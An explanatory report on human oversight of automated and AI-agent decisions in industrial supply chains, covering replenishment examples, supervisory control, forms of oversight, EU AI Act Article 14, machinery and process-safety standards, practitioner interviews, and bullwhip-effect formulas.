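# Human oversight of autonomous decisions in industrial supply chains

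## Machine decisions in supply chains and the forms of human oversight

A supply chain is the network of suppliers, factories, warehouses, carriers and shops through which goods reach customers. Software now makes many routine supply chain decisions, such as how much of an item to order, which job a machine runs next and when a valve opens. Human oversight means that people monitor these decisions, stop or change them when necessary, and take over when the software fails.

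Catching a machine's errors, adjusting its decisions and working without it are different tasks. A planner who catches a mistaken order for 10,000 units may still make sound orders worse by adjusting them, and neither skill is much help to a warehouse crew that has to ship goods from paper lists after a computer failure. Evidence that people do one of these tasks well is therefore weak evidence about the others.

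### Where machines decide

Highly connected, partly self-controlling production is usually called Industry 4.0, a term that Derigent, Cardin and Trentesaux (2020), in *Industry 4.0*, trace to a 2011 publication. Acatech, the German National Academy of Science and Engineering, describes it as networks of manufacturing resources that carry sensors, configure themselves and respond to events on their own. Derigent and colleagues compared five earlier accounts and listed ten features that an Industry 4.0 plant should have. All five accounts include autonomous, decentralised decision-making, but only one includes sustainability.

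Cimini, Pirola and colleagues write in *A Human-in-the-loop manufacturing control architecture* that operators increasingly make decisions from data instead of doing physical and routine tasks. Smart sensors, for example, process their readings before passing them on, so the operator receives a summary. This saves effort, but supervisors then judge a plant from figures that a machine has already condensed.

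Machines decide at several layers, and the lowest is equipment control. It belongs to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the control loop as the basic unit. In a cold store, a sensor measures the air temperature, a controller compares it with a target (the set point), and an actuator turns the cooling up or down. The next measurement starts the cycle again, which makes this a feedback loop. Each cycle takes milliseconds to minutes. The operator changes the set point on a screen and leaves the switching to the controller. The guide distinguishes this closed loop from an open loop, where the output follows established settings, and from manual mode, where people do all the controlling.

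One layer up, warehouse execution software turns customers' orders into tasks, specifying which items to fetch, which carton to pack them in and which truck to load first. A packer who sees that the items will not fit can override the software by using a larger carton, and this override may leave no record.

Replenishment means deciding when to reorder an item and how much to order. A supermarket's software might forecast demand for each item overnight, compare the forecast with the stock, and propose or place the orders. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, describe the core of current practice as mathematical rules that produce a recommendation and a human expert who accepts, adjusts or overrides it. Planners can also step in earlier by changing the forecast, which forecasters call judgmental adjustment.

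The newest layer consists of AI agents, programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding a supplier and negotiating the price. When buyer and supplier both use them, one agent's decision becomes the other's input with no person in between. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions a single international competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. It also describes Project Deal, in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of employees of the AI company Anthropic, and the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. A staff marketplace is very different from industrial purchasing, but the result suggests that a firm could lose a little money on every deal to a counterpart with a better agent, and supervisors might not notice because no single deal would look like an error.

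At each layer, a firm chooses how much autonomy to give the machine. Boute (2021) describes four stages for control towers, the central platforms firms use to monitor a supply network. In the first, visibility, people see events across the network. In the second, people also receive alerts about problems with deliveries or lead times. In the third, decision support, software agents recommend actions and people decide. In the fourth, the autonomous stage, the agents run the network without human intervention.

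### One order from sales data to delivery

In an example with invented figures, a shop sells about 100 jackets a week. The sequence of events follows the inventory model that Baek and colleagues use. On Monday, the software reads the sales history and the current stock. A person can look at the same figures and correct them, for instance by removing a sports club's one-off purchase of 60 jackets.

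Next the software forecasts demand and sets a stock target. The target depends on the lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. With a lead time of two weeks, the goods in the shop and on order have to cover three weeks of sales, about 300 jackets, plus a reserve. The reserve depends on what a missed sale costs compared with an unsold jacket. If a sale earns *p* and holding a jacket for a week costs *h*, the standard rule is to set a target that covers demand with probability *p*/(*p* + *h*), which is 80 per cent when *p* = 4 and *h* = 1. If weekly sales follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and one week's sales do not affect the next, the target is about 329. A planner can change the forecast at this step, or the assumed lead time and costs. Changes to the assumed lead time or costs also affect later orders.

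The shop has 90 jackets in stock and 150 on the way, so the software proposes ordering 329 − 240 = 89 more. A guardrail, a fixed limit that software enforces on an automated decision-maker, may cap the quantity. The order then either goes straight to the supplier or waits for a planner, who can approve, change or cancel it. Until the order is released, changing it takes little more than the planner's time. Once the supplier has started work, stopping the order depends on the contract, and once the truck has left, the shop can at best redirect the goods or send them back. When the jackets arrive, someone counts them, and the software uses the count in its next calculation.

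The count matters because some orders never arrive. Baek and colleagues include such lost orders in their model, and the mathematical rule still treats them as goods in transit. If the carrier has lost the 150 jackets, the right order is 239, but the software still proposes 89, and the sales figures look normal until the shelves are empty. A planner who only asks whether 89 looks reasonable will approve it, although a one-minute call to the supplier could reveal the loss.

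Orders pass disturbances up the supply chain. A shop that sells a steady 100 jackets a week may aim to stock three weeks' forecast sales. If sales rise to 110 a week and the forecast follows, the stock target rises by 30. The shop then orders 140 jackets, 110 to replace those it sold and 30 to raise its stock. A 10 per cent rise in sales has become a 40 per cent rise in orders, which the wholesaler's software may treat as a 40 per cent rise in demand. The bullwhip effect is this growth in the variability of orders as they pass from the customer up to the factory. A planner who adds another 20 jackets out of worry makes the effect larger.

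### Three meanings of supervisory control

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" in three easily confused senses. The one relevant to human oversight is an arrangement in which a machine runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to establish this usage. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give it a strict and a broad definition. In the strict version, the computer receives feedback from the process and acts on it with only general authorisation from the supervisor. In the broad version, it may only condense data for display or turn the operator's commands into detailed actions. Their simplest example of an intervention is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens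 the door.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. A replenishment planner, for example, would choose how often the shop may run out of jackets, enter the settings, watch the stock, cancel a faulty order and revise the settings after the season. One supervisor may oversee many automatic controllers and so cannot follow everything that happens. Sheridan and Hennessy also record the belief at the time that, for most complex processes, people were far better than computers at optimising in unusual circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the goals and equations for such cases. This is still a common reason for sending exceptions to a person, although Bainbridge (1983) had already argued that automation can expand the problems of the human operator instead of removing them.

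Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is a class of operational technology (OT) system that gathers readings from scattered sites, such as pipelines or stretches of railway, displays them in a control centre and carries commands back. In one layout that NIST describes, the centre polls its field devices at set intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new set points as required. The commands may come from an operator or from the system itself, so using SCADA does not mean that a person is supervising closely.

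In the mathematical theory of supervisory control, the supervisor is a rule that enables or disables events in a model of a plant, rather than a person. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) traces this approach to Ramadge and Wonham in the 1980s.

### Approval, exception and periodic guidance

In 2021, Boute and Jan Van Mieghem distinguished between human control and human oversight of automated operations. Baek and colleagues built this distinction into an inventory game. Under human control, the participant saw the recommended order and the AI system's written reasoning, then entered the final quantity. Under human oversight, the AI system placed the orders, and the participant could give it strategic advice every four periods.

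Most AI research uses "oversight" more broadly, to cover both arrangements. In this sense, it takes at least three forms. In case-by-case approval, a person makes the final decision on each machine recommendation. In oversight by exception, the machine acts unless a person steps in, usually after an alert. In periodic guidance, a person adjusts the machine's instructions at intervals and leaves individual decisions to it.

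The forms of oversight differ in practice when the person does nothing. An order that needs approval waits, and the shop may run out of jackets. Under oversight by exception, the order goes out whether or not it is correct. Under periodic guidance, the old instructions stay in force until the next review, even if the market changed the day after the last one. Firms will tend to require approval when they can tolerate a delay more easily than an unexamined mistake.

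How much scrutiny a form of oversight provides also depends on the workload. A planner with four hours to approve 400 recommendations has 36 seconds for each, which is enough to spot an absurd quantity but too little to phone a supplier. This is formally case-by-case approval, but in practice most orders will go through as they would under oversight by exception.

Firms can combine these forms of oversight. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sketches a purchasing system in which an agent places routine reorders without human approval but refers a multi-year exclusive contract above its limit to the procurement director. The director sees the terms, the evidence on the supplier and the policy that triggered the review, and can approve, reject or modify the deal. If the agent's negotiations repeatedly come close to breaching confidentiality over a quarter, the system can lower the limit. This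 is a design illustration without results from use. Because the limit applies to each commitment separately, a large mistake would reach the director, but thousands of small reorders based on a forecast that is 5 per cent too high would not.

### Oversight as a loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of an AI system in a specific task. Someone has to hold the job, with training and a place in the organisation. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, and decides whether to intervene. Any intervention changes what the overseer sees next, and the cycle repeats.

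Gaube and colleagues place this loop at three levels. In a supply chain, a planner would provide real-time oversight by correcting tonight's order. An analyst would provide systemic oversight by noticing over several weeks that forecasts for winter clothing run high and having the model retrained. At the third level, a compliance officer would check that automated purchasing follows regulations and contracts. People at the three levels need to communicate, because a planner who corrects the same error every night without telling anyone leaves its cause in place.

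Their framework also grades the effectiveness of oversight by how much it demands of people. Handover requires them to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires them to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires them to correct errors and leave good outputs alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would separately. These grades correspond roughly to working by hand in an outage, correcting a wrong decision and improving on a sound one. The framework presents them as "increasingly demanding", though handover may well be the hardest for a warehouse that has run on software for fifteen years.

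The framework came out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, none of which is a supply chain. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This risk would probably also arise where a buyer and a planner both see the same order.

### What an effective overseer needs

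*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions a person must meet to reduce risk reliably.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning an action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, that might be a stop button. A stop button that does not work is only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. In purchasing, a "cancel" field on the screen is a pseudo-option if it no longer has any effect because the supplier received the order an hour ago.

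Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what may go wrong, and what an intervention would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. The planner with the lost jackets has full power over the order but still fails because they lack one fact about a shipment.

In this account, self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. The example given is supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Staying attentive depends as much on the design of the job as on the person's character. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current AI agents wear down their overseers' ability to oversee them, while the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users.

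Finally, a person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk in question. A manager whose bonus depends only on never running out of stock has a reason to raise every order, however good the software's figure is. Even with the necessary power, facts and concentration, such a manager will override the software to protect the bonus.

Sterz and colleagues support the four conditions with argument rather than experiment, and they call the evidence on human oversight mixed. The conditions are more useful for finding out why an arrangement cannot work than for showing in advance that one will, mainly because epistemic access is hard to establish. Whether a planner knows enough to improve on a forecast is usually in dispute, and the planner's confidence or job title is not enough to show it. The conditions also concern reducing risk, whereas most replenishment decisions aim at profit, so a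 person can be well placed to prevent a disaster but unable to improve a routine order.

### Measuring the result

Whether the person does better has to be measured. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to tell real warning signs from harmless variation. The observer can miss a bad decision or change a good one. Studies of oversight therefore need to count both the errors that people catch and the sound decisions that they spoil.

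The number of correct orders that a planner changes is easy to neglect and often determines whether oversight helps. Suppose software places 1,000 orders, of which 20 are wrong. A planner corrects 15 of the 20 but also changes 5 per cent of the 980 correct orders, making 49 unnecessary changes. The planner may still have improved the results overall if each of the 15 errors would have been ruinous and the 49 changes were small, so the counts alone are not enough to judge the review.

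It is hard to tell which orders were wrong, because an order that leaves 40 jackets unsold after a warm November may have been the best choice given the information available in October. Researchers who judge each decision by its outcome will count lucky overrides as good decisions and unlucky software orders as errors, so they need to study many decisions or use a setting where they know the right answer.

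Time to intervene is the time from the first sign of trouble until the correction takes effect, and it has to be judged against the time available before damage occurs. Two hours is quick for a weekly order that leaves in the evening but may be far too slow for a pressure vessel. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet some control timing requirements reliably, making automatic controllers necessary.

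The last group of measures concerns consequences. Baek and colleagues calculate profit in each period as the margin on units sold minus the cost of holding unsold stock. Retailers also track service, such as the share of demand they meet from stock, and plants record injuries and dangerous events. These measures can conflict, since a larger order may improve service but lower profit. Safety needs separate treatment because serious accidents are rare, and a year of good averages can pass without one.

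Evaluating any form of human oversight requires comparing its results with what the machine would have achieved alone. In a simulated shop, researchers can hold demand and deliveries fixed and run both the software's orders and the planner's, as Baek and colleagues did. A company sees only the results of the order it placed and has to estimate what the alternative would have produced.

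## What designs, standards and laws require, and what firms report

Laws, standards and design documents set out what human supervisors should be able to do, while surveys and interviews record what practitioners believe or recommend. These sources show what people intend and cannot show whether supervision improves decisions, but they can reveal tasks that nobody has planned for.

### Recovery plans in which machines decide

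In *Cyber Risk at the Edge*, Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2020) argue that digital supply chains need plans for recovering from cyberattacks, supported by machine learning, in which machines make autonomous decisions. They say feedback mechanisms and "supervisory control of actions" should support the response. They also point out that a single failure can cascade through connected systems, and that small and medium-sized firms lack the resources to control a whole supply chain.

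One study reviewed 173 academic and industry papers and grouped the recurring ideas into categories. It also examined 15 Industry 4.0 programmes and compared five in detail: the Industrial Internet Consortium in the United States, the UK's digital strategy, Japan's Industrial Value Chain Initiative, Germany's Industrie 4.0 and Russia's National Technology Initiative. All five covered autonomous decisions in some form, but none had worked out a recovery plan. The Industrial Internet Consortium came closest, but its documents only mention disaster recovery and do not include it in the design.

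This finding comes from strategy documents, so it does not establish that factories lack recovery plans. Radanliev and colleagues found it hard to accept that Japan had overlooked recovery, and thought it more likely that the Japanese reports were unclear. A plant may have a well-rehearsed plan that no national programme mentions, and even a long chapter on recovery would not have shown that any plant could carry it out.

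The recommendation that machines should decide during recovery has weaker support than the finding about the gap. It rests on a citation to one earlier publication, and the phrase about supervisory control rests on a citation to another. Radanliev and colleagues did not test either idea in a working supply chain. According to the journal version of *Cyber risk at the edge*, they discussed their categories with 20 experts and engineers from research centres at Cisco and Fujitsu. Three of the eight authors worked at Cisco, which sells network and security equipment. These discussions could establish whether the categories made sense to specialists, but not whether machines would restore deliveries faster or more safely than people.

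It is also unclear whether "supervisory control" in this recommendation involves a person. Elsewhere, the paper uses the term for control that passes from digital systems to physical equipment and lets machines configure and organise themselves, whereas Sheridan's operator sets goals and intervenes. A firm could therefore follow the recommendation without giving anyone a role in the recovery. This would be risky if the attack had damaged data the machines need. For example, if an intruder had altered the stock records, automatic recovery would restart ordering from the wrong quantities, and someone would have to count the stock to discover the error.

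### The "magic human"

Derigent and colleagues, citing Trentesaux and Millot (2016), criticize classical designs for often relying on a "magic human" who is always in charge and always makes good decisions in the time allowed.

The objection comes from research on distributed manufacturing control, in which products, machines and orders each have a digital counterpart that makes decisions and negotiates with the others. A half-finished gearbox's counterpart, for example, might choose which machine performs the next operation. Each unit has little information beyond its immediate surroundings, which helps it react quickly, but together the units can behave in ways that nobody programmed, such as routing products around a broken machine and back to it after the repair. These interactions can also end in deadlock. An operator called to clear it has to work out how dozens of locally sensible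 choices stopped the line, and the design may allow only a few minutes for this.

Derigent and colleagues propose treating the operator as one more decision-making unit and adding a digital companion that helps the operator understand the situation. They expect this to integrate people effectively, but they base that expectation on the design's intended properties, not on trials with operators. Assuming that the companion always explains the right thing in time would be no safer than the assumption it replaces. They consider these systems hard to evaluate even without an operator, because there are few standard test scenarios and those do not cover the range of real plants. They cite a study of a tyre-making system in which distributed control raised productivity by 4 per cent over classical methods in two example scenarios. That result concerns the machines' response to breakdowns and does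 not measure the operator's contribution.

More recent work suggests that designers still take little account of individual workers' condition. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) surveys 39 papers on monitoring workers, including them in production planning and letting them influence automated decisions. Most planning models treat a worker as a resource with a fixed speed. Those that include fatigue usually rely on averages or a preset curve, so they assign two people at the end of a shift the same fatigue even if one has barely slept.

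Pereira and colleagues found no publicly documented and validated system that combined live measurements of workers' condition with planning decisions and workers' feedback. Their survey excluded proprietary industrial systems, so some firms may have one. One controller in the survey adjusts the workflow and allows human override, but it considers only the state of machines and workpieces, so it cannot detect whether the person with the override is fit to use it. Fatigue is also hard to measure. In a study of 43 factory workers, models trained on one demographic group performed much worse on others.

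### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026).

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which a year-end review of the logs would not achieve. Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not lost profit or empty shelves. It covers both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters especially where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among these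 requirements.

Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it), or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. Suppose a warehouse uses AI to assign tasks according to each worker's past performance, and a shift manager oversees it. "As appropriate and proportionate", the manager must be able to:

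- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, which might mean knowing that it has very little data on new staff;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, so that a score of 0.7 beside a worker's name is not mistaken for a measure of speed when it expresses the system's confidence;
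- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output, for instance by giving a heavy round to someone else;
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule will rarely matter in a supply chain.

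Most of paragraph 4 concerns the overseer's knowledge and power to act. It leaves out fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues also consider necessary.

The clause on automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions how authorities could enforce a duty to enable people to be aware of the bias, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause it. A warning on every screen about over-reliance would do little to help a shift manager who has ten seconds for each assignment. Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

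Article 14 is mainly about correcting or stopping a harmful system. It does not cover whether people improve on sound decisions or require a firm to keep operating without the system. A warehouse could therefore meet the requirement for a safe stop and then be unable to ship goods.

### Which supply chain systems the Act covers

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk through product law or through a list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) deal with the product route, which covers AI systems that are products under certain EU laws or safety components of such products. The list of uses, in Annex III of the Act, has eight areas, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Critical infrastructure and employment are the most relevant to supply chains.

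For infrastructure, the list of high-risk systems includes safety components used in running road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. That system would be high-risk, but a retailer's ordering software running in the same centre would not be, even if it decided what a thousand shops received each morning.

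Complaix's *Annex III explained* includes work allocation in the employment category, alongside decisions on recruitment, promotion and dismissal. The Act covers task allocation only when it is based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The category therefore includes software that ranks workers by past speed and gives them different jobs, but probably not software that sends the nearest free worker to the next shelf.

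Article 6, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. One qualifying condition is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. A firm that claims an exemption because its software only recommends and a person decides would have a weak argument if that person accepted nearly every recommendation. The way people use a system can therefore affect its legal status.

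The EU AI Act does not list demand forecasting, replenishment, supplier negotiation or freight routing as high-risk uses in their own right. In most firms, then, a planner's power to cancel an order for 10,000 jackets will come from the employer and not from Article 14, the Act's human oversight requirement. This fits the Act's aim of protecting people's safety and rights, but the Act may not cover some software whose errors could harm people. A wholesaler's faulty forecast could leave patients without medicine, for example, yet forecasting software is not obviously a safety component of any product or infrastructure on the Act's list.

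Firms do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had proposed tying the start to readiness, but the regulation set fixed delays instead. Evidence on how the Article 14 duties work under enforcement is therefore at least a year away.

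### Machinery, plant control and independent protection

A separate EU law, the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety rules for factory and warehouse machines, including those with AI safety functions such as avoiding collisions or detecting people. It will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions.

These functions could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus avoids this overlap by no longer applying the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery. Article 14 is one of those requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. EUROGIP cautions that the practical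 effect will depend on the act's contents.

The change means that the new machinery rules may apply before the AI requirements are in place. From January 2027, a vision system that stops a warehouse truck when someone steps in front of it will have to meet the general safety requirements. Until specific standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use relevant standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

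The Machinery Regulation already contains a form of human oversight for self-driving mobile machines. Its "supervisory function" lets a person watch such a machine remotely and intermittently, receive information or alerts, and give limited commands, such as stopping it or moving it to a safe position. The person intervenes by exception, so the value of this oversight depends on whether alerts arrive before a dangerous situation develops.

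For industrial control, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether its use in operational technology is justified, set up governance, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills needed when it fails, which Article 14 does not address. The guidance is voluntary, and its publication does not show how many plants follow it.

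Industrial safety standards are more cautious and do not rely on the control software or its supervisor as the last line of protection. IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, calls for protective systems that are separate from the ordinary control system and independent enough to keep working if it fails. For example, if a controller is meant to hold a vessel at 6 bar, a separate sensor, logic unit and valve could cut off the feed at 9 bar, whatever the controller was doing. Neither a bad set point from an AI system nor a distracted operator would then disable the protection. This is a practical answer to the "magic human", because the design allows for the person sometimes failing.

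Independent protection works best when engineers can define danger in advance and measure it directly. Purchasing has no fixed threshold comparable to a pressure limit of 9 bar, because an order for 5,000 coats may make sense in September but be a serious mistake in February. A limit on order size is the closest substitute, but it often depends on the same data as the order. For example, a cap of three times the forecast offers no protection if the forecast is already ten times too high. A fixed spending limit, or one based on a separate record of past sales, would be more independent, but it might also block a justified response to a surge in demand.

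### What practitioners report

Published indicators of interest in AI are weak evidence of how much freedom firms give it. *Agentic AI for Supply Chain Resilience* (Pogna, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, cites an index of managers' priorities from the Association for Supply Chain Management in which AI scores 68.18 out of 100 for impact and urgency. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply chain software with AI agents will rise from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. Spending is a poor guide to autonomy too, since a firm can buy an agent and require approval for everything it does. Neither figure measures the share of orders sent without a person's approval.

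Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells supply chain software and so has a commercial interest in adoption. The article describes autonomous operations in which the time from detecting a disruption to acting on it shrinks from days to minutes. Metzger argues that firms should decide beforehand when agents may act alone, when they need approval and when they must escalate a decision. In this approach, people first validate the agents' proposals, the firm records these decisions, and the agents gain autonomy as the system learns from them.

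Past approvals are an unreliable basis for expanding an agent's autonomy. If hurried planners approve 98 per cent of orders without checking them, the agent will look highly accurate even if it isn't. Before relying on the approval record, a firm could examine what happened to the approved orders, or insert a few known errors and count how many the planners catch.

Gieger and Metzger acknowledge that poorly governed systems can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale. They also warn that firms using similar data and logic could all turn to the same suppliers or carriers during a disruption. Approving orders one at a time would not prevent this, because each order would look reasonable to a buyer who could not see what other firms were ordering from the same supplier.

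A broader group of specialists also expects people to keep the main judgments. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision statement by 42 contributors, mostly academics but also some people from companies including JD.com, IBM and Microsoft. They include Robert Boute and Jan Van Mieghem, who drew the distinction between human control and human oversight. The contributors describe models that recommend actions under stated assumptions, while managers choose the objectives, check that the assumptions fit the situation and make exceptions when conditions change. The contributors are not a representative sample of managers, since IBM and Microsoft sell AI systems and the group came together through a book on AI in supply chains. Their division of labour is sensible, but the statement does not measure how often managers notice that an assumption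 no longer holds.

Pogna's thesis gives more detail on which approvals practitioners would keep. Pogna interviewed three AI experts and three supply chain experts, then ran an online focus group with a supply chain expert from a fresh food delivery company, an employee of a consumer goods company and a data analyst who was also an interviewee. Pogna then held further interviews, including two at Airbus with an automation engineer and a pilot. A second focus group consisted of four consultants, who may have a commercial interest in AI projects.

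All three members of the first group saw agents as a way to extend people's ability to notice and coordinate, and wanted people to keep the strategic decisions. The group drew a line between reading and acting:

| Area | Always allowed | Not allowed without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read and combine internal data, propose changes | Change plans, production schedules, delivery routes or resources |
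| Communication | Ask staff and customers questions to clarify needs | Contact suppliers, partners or customers without explicit consent |
| Money | No permission listed | Transactions and financial commitments, which the rules exclude altogether |
| Records | Store information for later exchanges | Change master data or share information beyond the agreed scope |

The rules include customers both in what an agent may do alone and in what needs consent, so a firm adopting them would have to decide whether an agent needs consent to ask a customer a simple question. Under the stricter financial rule, an agent could notice that a carrier had lost 150 jackets and propose a larger order, but it could not place the order. Replenishment software that releases routine orders by itself would break the same rule. The group also wanted agents to escalate any situation with financial implications. In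 purchasing, that could mean almost every decision, so applying the rule literally would amount to case-by-case approval.

Pogna recommends matching an agent's autonomy to the organisation's demonstrated capacity to govern it, monitor it and reverse its actions. In the thesis, Pogna uses aviation as a model but acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Aircraft automation has predictable architectures and mandatory certification, while supply chains combine many different systems under commercially negotiated terms. When a buyer's agent makes a mistake, the supplier cannot always reverse the delivery.

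One participant had gone beyond discussion and built an agent that handles claims against suppliers for defective goods. Extra steps and unclear requirements had originally discouraged staff from reporting defects. The company then introduced standard categories, which made reports quicker to file but removed some of the written detail needed to establish who was responsible. As reports increased and supplier deadlines became stricter, handling each case by hand became impractical.

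The new agent reads the remaining comments, splits each report into items, identifies the type of problem and the responsible party, collects photographs and drafts an email to the supplier. It sends a case to a person when its confidence is low, information is missing or it detects an error. People also do the final review of ambiguous or high-risk cases. The company moved towards oversight by exception because of high volume and tight deadlines, without first showing that it produced better decisions.

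Pogna credits the agent with faster claims, better records and a stronger position in disputes. This assessment rests on an interview with the participant and documents the participant supplied, not on an independent comparison with the old process. The escalation rule catches cases in which the agent is uncertain but misses those in which it is confident and wrong. If it attributes crushed fruit to a farm when a delivery van did the damage, the claim may look complete and go through without review. The farm will probably object, which gives the company a chance to correct the mistake. If the agent wrongly attributes damage to the company's own van, no supplier has a reason to complain, and the company loses the money.

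## Theory: when feedback and human intervention can correct a supply chain

A supplier's complaint can alert a company to a mistake by its claims agent, but the company may still correct it badly. Engineers and operations researchers have worked out when a correction, by software or by a person, reduces an error and when it makes the error worse.

### Why delay amplifies orders

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, put a lower limit on the bullwhip effect for a shop that updates its forecast and stock target every week. If the shop forecasts by averaging its last *p* weeks of sales, and its target covers *L* weeks, then

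variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* defines *L* as the lead time plus one, because the stock also has to last until the next chance to order. The jacket shop has a lead time of two weeks, so *L* = 3.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, derive the limit from the way the shop calculates its order. Each week it replaces last week's sales and adds or subtracts any change in its stock target. When a new week enters the average, the oldest week drops out. The average moves by the difference between the two weeks divided by *p*, and the target moves *L* times as far. The order is therefore

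(1 + *L*/*p*) × newest week's sales − (*L*/*p*) × sales in the week that dropped out

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the shop orders 1.4 times the newest week's sales minus 0.4 times the dropped week's sales. If one week's sales do not affect another's, the variance of its orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of its sales.

For example, a shop sells 100 units a week, then 120 in one busy week, then 100 again. It orders 128 after the busy week, 100 in each of the next four weeks, and 92 when the busy week drops out of the average. The supplier sees orders jump by 28, although sales rose by only 20, and then dip by 8 five weeks later with no explanation. The shop followed its rule correctly throughout.

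The formula gives a minimum because the shop usually also holds a reserve and re-estimates its size every week. In the example, a reserve that covers demand with 80 per cent probability raises the minimum only from 2.12 to about 2.18, according to Simchi-Levi's formula for sales that follow a bell curve. The derivation also assumes that the shop can return surplus goods free of charge whenever the calculated order is negative, but this assumption made little difference in simulations that Chen and colleagues report. The pattern of demand can have a larger effect. If busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, with a correlation of 0.9 between one week and the next, the minimum falls to 1.46.

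Amplification compounds along a chain. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory all have *L* = 2 and *p* = 5. If each sees only the orders of the stage below, each multiplies the variance by at least 2.12, so the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20, times that of customer demand. If the shop shares its sales data and all four use the same forecast, the formula uses their total delay of 8, and the variance is multiplied by 1 + 16/5 + 128/25 = 9.32. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20 units, the factory's orders would have a standard deviation of about 90 without shared data and 61 with it.

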